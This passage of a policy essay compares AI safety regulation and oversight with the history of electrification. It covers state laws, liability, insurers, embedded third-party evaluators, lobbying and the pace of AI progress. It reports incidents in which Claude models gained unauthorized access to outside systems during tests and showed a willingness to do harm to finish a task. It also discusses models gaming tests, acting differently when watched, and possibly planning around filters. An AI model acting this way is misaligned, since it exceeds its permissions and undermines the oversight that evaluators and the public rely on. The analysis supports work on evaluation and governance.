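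SB 53 leaves each company to write its own framework, and a company may weaken its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. The law would not have held Anthropic to the promise it dropped, but it does stop a company from quietly ignoring a promise that is still on its website, a smaller but useful protection.

The US government has relied on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) adds that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project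 optimism and police yourselves." An accord like this lowers s only if each company expects the others to keep their word. Nobody can fine a company that breaks it. The White House was considering making the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

### Paying for the harm

In the United States, someone harmed by an AI system usually has to sue under ordinary state law and prove that the company was negligent or the product was defective. Since January 2026, California has barred companies that built or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the system acted on its own. Congress took a similar defense away from the railroads in the coupler law of 1893.

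European consumers are about to get stronger rights. A revised product liability directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. An injured person has to show that a defect caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. The directive covers injury, damage to private property and lost personal data, but not a business's lost profits. In 2025 the Commission dropped a separate directive that would have made it easier to sue over AI in other ways.

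Business customers mostly depend on their contracts, and the standard terms of both Anthropic and OpenAI cap most claims at about a year's fees. A customer that pays $28,000 a year and loses $1 million of work to a misbehaving agent would recover less than 3 percent of the loss. So λ is close to zero for ordinary commercial accidents, unless the customer is large enough to negotiate. For a catastrophe, λ is limited because a developer can't pay more than it is worth.

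Insurers could put a price on some of this risk, as fire insurers did when they charged less for buildings with approved wiring, but so far many have been backing away. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy language for American insurers, introduced clauses that let them exclude generative AI from general liability cover. A few specialists are entering the market, including the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that tests AI agents against its own safety standard and then arranges cover for them. A fault in a widely used model could hurt thousands of policyholders on the same day, whereas early electrical insurers could expect fires in one building at a time. Insurers also have few past AI losses from which to calculate premiums.

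### What outside evaluators can see and publish

Customers can't inspect a developer's safety work, so someone else has to inspect it and tell them the results. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran an early exercise of this kind with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. METR stated in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that, apart from exceptions it marked, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

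Anthropic then offered a METR team much deeper, "employee-like access", which it announced on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment, desks and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in predefined categories and decides what falls into them. Dmytro Syzov (2026), in a Ukrainian report on the announcement, gives customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture as examples.

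Three weeks later, METR published its first large assessment, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The conclusions were METR's own, but according to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. For this report the company could redact any non-public information, a broader right than the one it had described in October. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

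That is a respectable reason, since helping rivals speed up would make the race worse. But a company would also want this for commercial reasons, and an outsider can't tell which motive is at work. METR did publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and it disagreed with its host in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

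OpenAI's program is narrower. Sam Altman promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". On 16 November the company named four groups in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will look for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them.

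| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | No end date announced | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Similar to the company's risk assessors | Selected models, training records and staff | A handful of models and selected tests |
| Main limits on publishing | Redactions, with the company deciding what qualifies | Redactions, and nothing from staff conversations without confirmation | Redactions, and nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
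| May describe the limits publicly | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's explanation that it can publish what an employee says in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes the fact independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. An employee who mentions a problem can therefore tell Apollo where to look, even if Apollo can't publish the remark itself.

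Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objects that the evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the groups seem free to talk to staff. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports her criticism and OpenAI's reply that no standards for this kind of work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. OpenAI and Transluce have already agreed on a fuller assessment in early 2027. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and will give its unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

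Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. But banks can't choose or dismiss their examiners, whereas both AI companies chose their evaluators and, before the programs began, had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic also declined in September to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute.

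Even an examiner with full access would have trouble knowing what to check. In 1889 New York's health experts could measure the voltage on a circuit and compare it with a limit. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI safety is premature because no settled method exists for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. A model may do well on a test because it learned to game the test during training. Cotra therefore argues for publishing the evidence itself, so that other researchers can debate it and develop standards. If she is right, the redactions slow the research that an audit would need, in addition to reducing public confidence a little.

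Anthropic has set 15 December as its target for proposing how governments could support such evaluators, including their funding and independence.

### The charge against Anthropic

A company that asks for rules may be suspected of wanting them for its own benefit. On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a rush of state laws that he believed was hurting startups. Regulatory capture means bending regulation to serve the companies it is supposed to restrain. Sacks was responding to an essay by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark about his fear of the systems the company was building.

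Dario Amodei replied a week later. He pointed out that SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed, exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue from its main requirements. He added that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. This is a good answer to the complaint about startups, but it doesn't address the possibility that a rule burdens Anthropic's large rivals more than Anthropic itself.

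Sacks was a venture capitalist whose firm had invested in AI companies, so he had interests of his own, as did most of the people paying to influence the outcome. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes a patchwork of state AI laws, raised about $125 million in 2025. Its main backers were the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a frontier AI law and was running for Congress. By February 2026 Meta had committed about $65 million to its own political funds. That month Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards.

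On those figures, Anthropic's opponents had more than nine times as much to spend, although Leading the Future and Meta both had goals besides defeating safety laws. The two leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, were more even in ordinary federal lobbying, each reporting about $3 million for 2025. Meta reported about $26 million, but it lobbies on many other subjects.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, has meanwhile been investigating the companies that issue the warnings. In October, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency had begun looking into possible violations that summer. It reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The company said people at other AI companies had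 received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic warned that the inquiry could be expensive and force changes to the design of its models.

The inquiry makes it hard to believe that Anthropic has captured this regulator, but it doesn't show whether the laws Anthropic supports would favor the company. The agency is using its existing power over unfair and deceptive practices. That could make safety claims more credible, because a company that makes a false one risks a penalty. It could also lead companies to promise less, because a developer that has published a long safety policy has given investigators many more statements to check than one that has published nothing.

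### Edison's rules and Anthropic's

Edison's record suggests checking whether a safety rule would spare the company that stands to gain from it. The voltage limit that Harold Brown proposed would have spared Edison's own mains. SB 53 does apply to Anthropic, but Anthropic had been publishing a safety policy since 2023, so the law required less new work from it than from a competitor starting from nothing.

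Some of Anthropic's other proposals look more like Edison's. It has long supported strict limits on selling advanced chips to China, which would hold back Chinese competitors and leave more chips for American companies. A federal bill it drafted, which leaked in the autumn of 2026, would have overridden a good deal of state law. For that reason, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, considers the draft "not clearly superior to passing nothing." He usually favors stronger regulation, so his objection is harder to dismiss than one from Leading the Future. Amodei's proposal to slow all frontier AI development would bind his own company too, but the leading company has the most to gain from a rule that makes catching up harder.

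A seller could have met Brown's limit only by giving up what made alternating current cheap. SB 53 requires precautions that any large developer can take while selling the same kind of model, so it is closer to the coupler law, which let every railroad keep running trains. Chip controls ban an input, and a Chinese company can't satisfy them by taking precautions.

Many people with nothing to gain from Anthropic's success support AI safety rules. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 percent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if the rules slowed development. That July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who left Google to speak freely, backed a stricter California bill in 2024. But people who gained nothing from Edison's success, including New York's health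 experts and Elihu Thomson, also backed him on the danger. Their support was good evidence of the danger but much weaker evidence that a ban was the right response.

Anthropic's conduct over that 2024 bill, SB 1047, fits either side's account. It asked legislators to remove the state's power to act before any harm had occurred, and gave only lukewarm support to the amended bill, which the governor vetoed. A company trying to burden its competitors with regulation would be unlikely to weaken the bill most likely to do so. A critic can answer that Anthropic wanted a law it could easily comply with and got one a year later.

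The charge is fair about who benefits. Anthropic sells itself as the careful company, so public fear of careless AI helps it, and at least two of its proposals would burden others more than itself. The claim that the fear is manufactured is much weaker. Anthropic's founders worried about these dangers before they had a product to protect, as Edison worried about high voltage before he had an alternating-current competitor. Anthropic's opponents also have far more money at stake in avoiding rules than Edison's opponents had in keeping their wires. And Anthropic announced its $20 million gift itself, whereas Brown denied in court that he had any connection with Edison's company.

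Sacks's accusation conflates these two claims, as do many of the replies to it. A legislator can separate them by asking what a rival would have to do to comply. The Diamond Match Company made compliance possible for its rivals by giving up its patent. Anthropic has published the designs of its filters, which helps rivals comply. Sharing everything a competitor would need is harder because information about how dangerous a model is can also reveal how to build one, as the redactions in METR's report show.

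## Where does the comparison between electricity and AI fail?

No instrument can measure how dangerous an AI model is the way a voltmeter can for a wire. AI also differs from electricity in where its safety comes from, how bad an accident could be, how easily customers can switch suppliers, and how fast the technology improves. Some of these differences help a safety-first developer and others hurt it.

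### Measuring the danger

Thousands of people watched John Feeks die in the wires, but AI accidents can be hard to notice. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' computer systems. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that search missed some transcripts, and the company didn't discover a fourth incident, from January, until August. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts, had a Claude model review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found nothing else as serious.

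AI developers can at least search records of what a model did, but nobody in the 1880s could have run such a search to find out whose current had killed Feeks.

Judging what a model might do next is harder. Anthropic argued in its August risk report that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. Three METR researchers examined that argument in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do that much harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version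 also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

An electrician might similarly call a wire safe because its voltage is low, even if they doubt the insulation. That judgment no longer holds once someone raises the voltage, and AI models keep becoming more capable.

The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. The company could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and they changed none of their conclusions. But METR had met similar problems earlier in the year. In May, METR (2026) agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. Part of that evidence was a small survey of how Anthropic staff used the model, in which the company had counted one missing answer as a no. In June,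 METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find the upper limit of the model's abilities.

A circuit's voltage doesn't depend on whether an inspector is present, but an AI model may behave better when it recognizes a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this as a weakness in its own case, along with the possibility that abilities change suddenly as models grow.

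These differences put a safety-first developer in a worse position than Edison, whose customers could see his rivals' wires overhead and read about the dead linemen. Legislators also can't write a limit for AI as simple as the 300-volt limit Brown proposed.

### The model and its surroundings

Edison's system supplied low voltage everywhere its wires ran. An AI model's safety depends more on its surroundings, including what its user lets it do and who checks its work. In Anthropic's four incidents, the models were being tested without the cybersecurity safeguards used in the commercial versions, as is standard in such tests. They were told they had no internet access, but a mistake in an outside company's test environment had connected them.

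Anthropic has given two accounts of what caused the incidents. According to a critic's list that Mowshowitz reproduces, it told Congress in a letter it later walked back that they came from the misconfiguration "rather than evidence of misaligned goals". But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to both the company's security and the models, which it says showed motivated reasoning and were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. The second account fits the evidence better. When Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, the model took a series of unauthorized actions that no misconfiguration can explain.

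If both the network and the model were at fault, fixing either might have prevented the harm. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* for using many defenses at once, with alignment as only one of them. They think the most neglected is resilience, society's ability to withstand failures and recover from them. Electricity also became safer through many separate precautions, so the two technologies differ less here than they seem to.

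This helps a safety-first developer, which can add precautions and still sell the same kind of product as its rivals. But choosing a careful supplier isn't enough to make its customers safe. A business that gives a well-trained agent access to all its accounts may be taking a bigger risk than one that gives a badly trained agent access to none. The comparison with fuses is also limited because, unlike electricity, a sufficiently capable model might plan its way around the filter meant to stop it.

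### Accidents that nobody can undo

Engineers in the 1880s could study an electrical accident and change the equipment before many more people died. Anthropic's incidents have followed this pattern so far, because the company told the affected organizations and began changing its practices within about a month.

Some people fear an AI accident that would leave nobody to make the changes. So8res (2026) points out in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* that the people running AI companies often admit a substantial risk that superintelligent AI will wipe everyone out. Anthropic's report also analyzes irreversible threats separately from reversible ones, though it concludes that the company's safeguards would probably prevent its own use of the models from causing either kind of catastrophe.

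A small chance of one very large accident can outweigh many small accidents. By the earlier estimate, a ten-year delay in modern electrical protection would have caused up to 7,000 deaths. A 1 percent chance of an AI accident that kills a million people means 10,000 expected deaths. That result depends on the 1 percent, which we can't estimate from past accidents because none has been of this kind. Someone who thinks the chance is near zero can reasonably treat AI like electricity and fix problems as they appear.

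A larger potential accident makes a careful developer's defeat by a careless one more serious, but no more likely. Edison's defeat was tolerable because other people made alternating current safer afterwards. The prospect of an irreversible accident also gives governments a stronger reason to act early. The 1880s are a discouraging precedent, since New York's officials did little about the overhead wires until a man had died in front of them.

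### Changing suppliers

Switching suppliers is often easier for AI customers than it was for Edison's, who had motors and elevators that needed direct current. A few customers in Manhattan kept such equipment until 2007. A business that reaches an AI model over the internet can often move to a competitor's model by changing a few lines of code, although it then has to test its own product again.

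Businesses seem to switch AI suppliers less often than they could. In a July 2025 survey by the investment firm Menlo Ventures, only 11 percent had changed suppliers in the previous year, while 66 percent had moved to a newer model from the same supplier and 23 percent had changed nothing. Yet Menlo estimated that OpenAI's share of business use had fallen from 50 percent at the end of 2023 to 25 percent, while Anthropic's had risen from 12 percent to 32. Menlo had invested in Anthropic, so it had a reason to publicize those numbers, and they are more than a year old.

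Shares can move this quickly without many customers switching, because the market is growing and many businesses use several models. Westinghouse also caught up with Edison largely by selling to towns that had no station yet. Switching may become harder as people give agents access to their email and accounts, because a new agent would have to learn each user's habits and preferences again.

Because AI customers can switch more easily, a careful developer that falls behind can win them back with a better model. Edison could not do this in a town that had bought Westinghouse's generators. But a careless competitor can take customers just as quickly, so a safety measure that makes a model noticeably worse may reduce sales within weeks. Customers can also leave a company after a bad accident, if they hear about it.

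### How fast AI is improving

American electrical codes developed over decades, from the insurers' rules of 1881 to the first requirements for ground-fault interrupters around 1970. AI regulators have much less time if the technology keeps improving at its recent pace.

METR measures that pace with a "time horizon". It gives models tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people take to do them. It then fits a curve to the results, which in its simplest form is

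chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon (the task length at which the model succeeds half the time). If b is 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks of just under seven hours.

In January, METR (2026) estimated that AI models' time horizon had been doubling about every 131 days since 2023. By November, the estimate was about 110 days (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach as much as 27 hours on new, harder tasks. The European Union gave models already on sale in August 2025 two years to comply with its AI Act, during which the horizon would grow about a hundredfold at the November rate.

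The time a task takes a human is an imperfect measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Progress from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes the earlier gains look less impressive, but largely doesn't affect the recent ones, because the time horizon had passed 30 minutes by March 2025.

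A more serious objection is that a program can check the answers to the tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's tests of judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with OpenAI and Google data on real work inside those companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so at METR's latest rate, real work would be a year and a half behind the tests. Even with that lag, AI is still advancing very fast compared with electrical codes. But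 Naam also finds that the gap is widening, in which case the chart overstates the speed of progress as well as its level.

AI can also speed up its own development, which electric light could not do. In its November study of Anthropic, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own research work probably caused most of the speedup (summarized in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR cautions that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

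The speed of AI development mostly hurts the careful developer, because a competitor can gain a useful lead while a legislature is still debating. But some safety measures improve quickly too, as the falling cost of filters showed.

### Accidents, insurers and slow adoption

People interested in AI governance have drawn lessons about rules from electrification. One is that an accident makes officials willing to act for a time, as New York's were after Feeks's death. Companies with something to sell also take advantage of that time. Edison pressed for his ban, and gas companies, which were losing customers to both kinds of current, encouraged fear of electric wires even though gas lamps were deadlier. Rules written in such a hurry may restrict whichever company is in the news without addressing the cause of the accident. Electrification also suggests looking beyond legislatures, since fire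 insurers rewarded safer wiring years before there was a national code.

A second group of writers is reassured by how slowly electricity spread. In the 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies and expect AI to be one too. They explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. In a set of slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguishes between the invention of a method, the development of products, their early use, and the much slower adaptation of people and institutions.

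In a discussion published by O'Reilly, a speaker says that factories gained little when they first installed electricity, because owners replaced one big steam engine with one big motor and kept the old layout. The large gains came later, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the work. If AI spreads this slowly, governments will have years to write rules and insurers will have time to collect data on losses.

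*GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), a talk to historians, reports that people are taking up AI in "the most normal way imaginable". But early use has grown far faster than it did for electricity. Pearl Street had 513 customers after a year, while Meta's personal agent had more than 10 million after six weeks. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly answer that opening an account is only early use, and reorganizing a hospital or a court around AI will take much longer.

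*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that AI could have gradual effects and still not be continuous with earlier technologies. This is logically right, because a new kind of technology could also spread slowly at first. Anthropic's incidents suggest a more practical objection. The models involved reached other organizations' systems during testing, so the harm did not depend on customers adopting them. Slow adoption protects people from misuse and badly designed products, but much less from a capable model inside the company that built it.

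People who fear a catastrophe doubt that there will be time to learn from accidents. The national electrical code came eight years after Feeks's death, but Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts AI that fully automates its own improvement less than a year away. He allows that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could meet an obstacle. Much of the disagreement is about whether a superintelligent AI would still have to wait for people and institutions to adapt. Kapoor and colleagues think these bottlenecks will remain, and they describe the opposing view as technological determinism. Early electricity provides no evidence either way, because generators don't pursue goals.

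### Arguing from one case

Comparisons can also mislead people about policy before anyone examines the details. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, argues that metaphors for AI distort people's understanding and direct public concern at the wrong things. Sinha criticizes, among other things, President Trump's proposal to rename AI "super intelligence". Trump made the proposal in a speech to the United Nations, where he also said that whoever wins the AI race simply wins. The phrase "war of the currents" is similarly misleading because it suggests a single winner, although New York's electric company was still selling both alternating and direct current in 2007.

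One case is enough to disprove a general rule. Edison's defeat shows that the safer product doesn't always win, and the later history of alternating current shows that a dangerous technology doesn't have to stay dangerous. A case can also suggest causes to look for elsewhere. The copper rule explains why direct current lost the distant customers, and a researcher can check whether any AI safety measure becomes more expensive in the same way as its developer tries to reach more people.

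A single famous case says very little about how often safer products lose, because people choose it for its outcome. Suppose that a safer version competed with a riskier one in 20 well-known technologies. If the safer version loses only 10 percent of the time, the chance of finding at least one defeat among the 20 is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

If safer standards lose 90 percent of the time, someone who searches many past contests for a defeat is practically certain to find one. If they lose only 10 percent of the time, that person is still almost as likely to find one. Edison's defeat, found this way, is therefore weak evidence of how often safer standards lose. A defeat in a single contest picked at random would be stronger evidence, because it is nine times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one.
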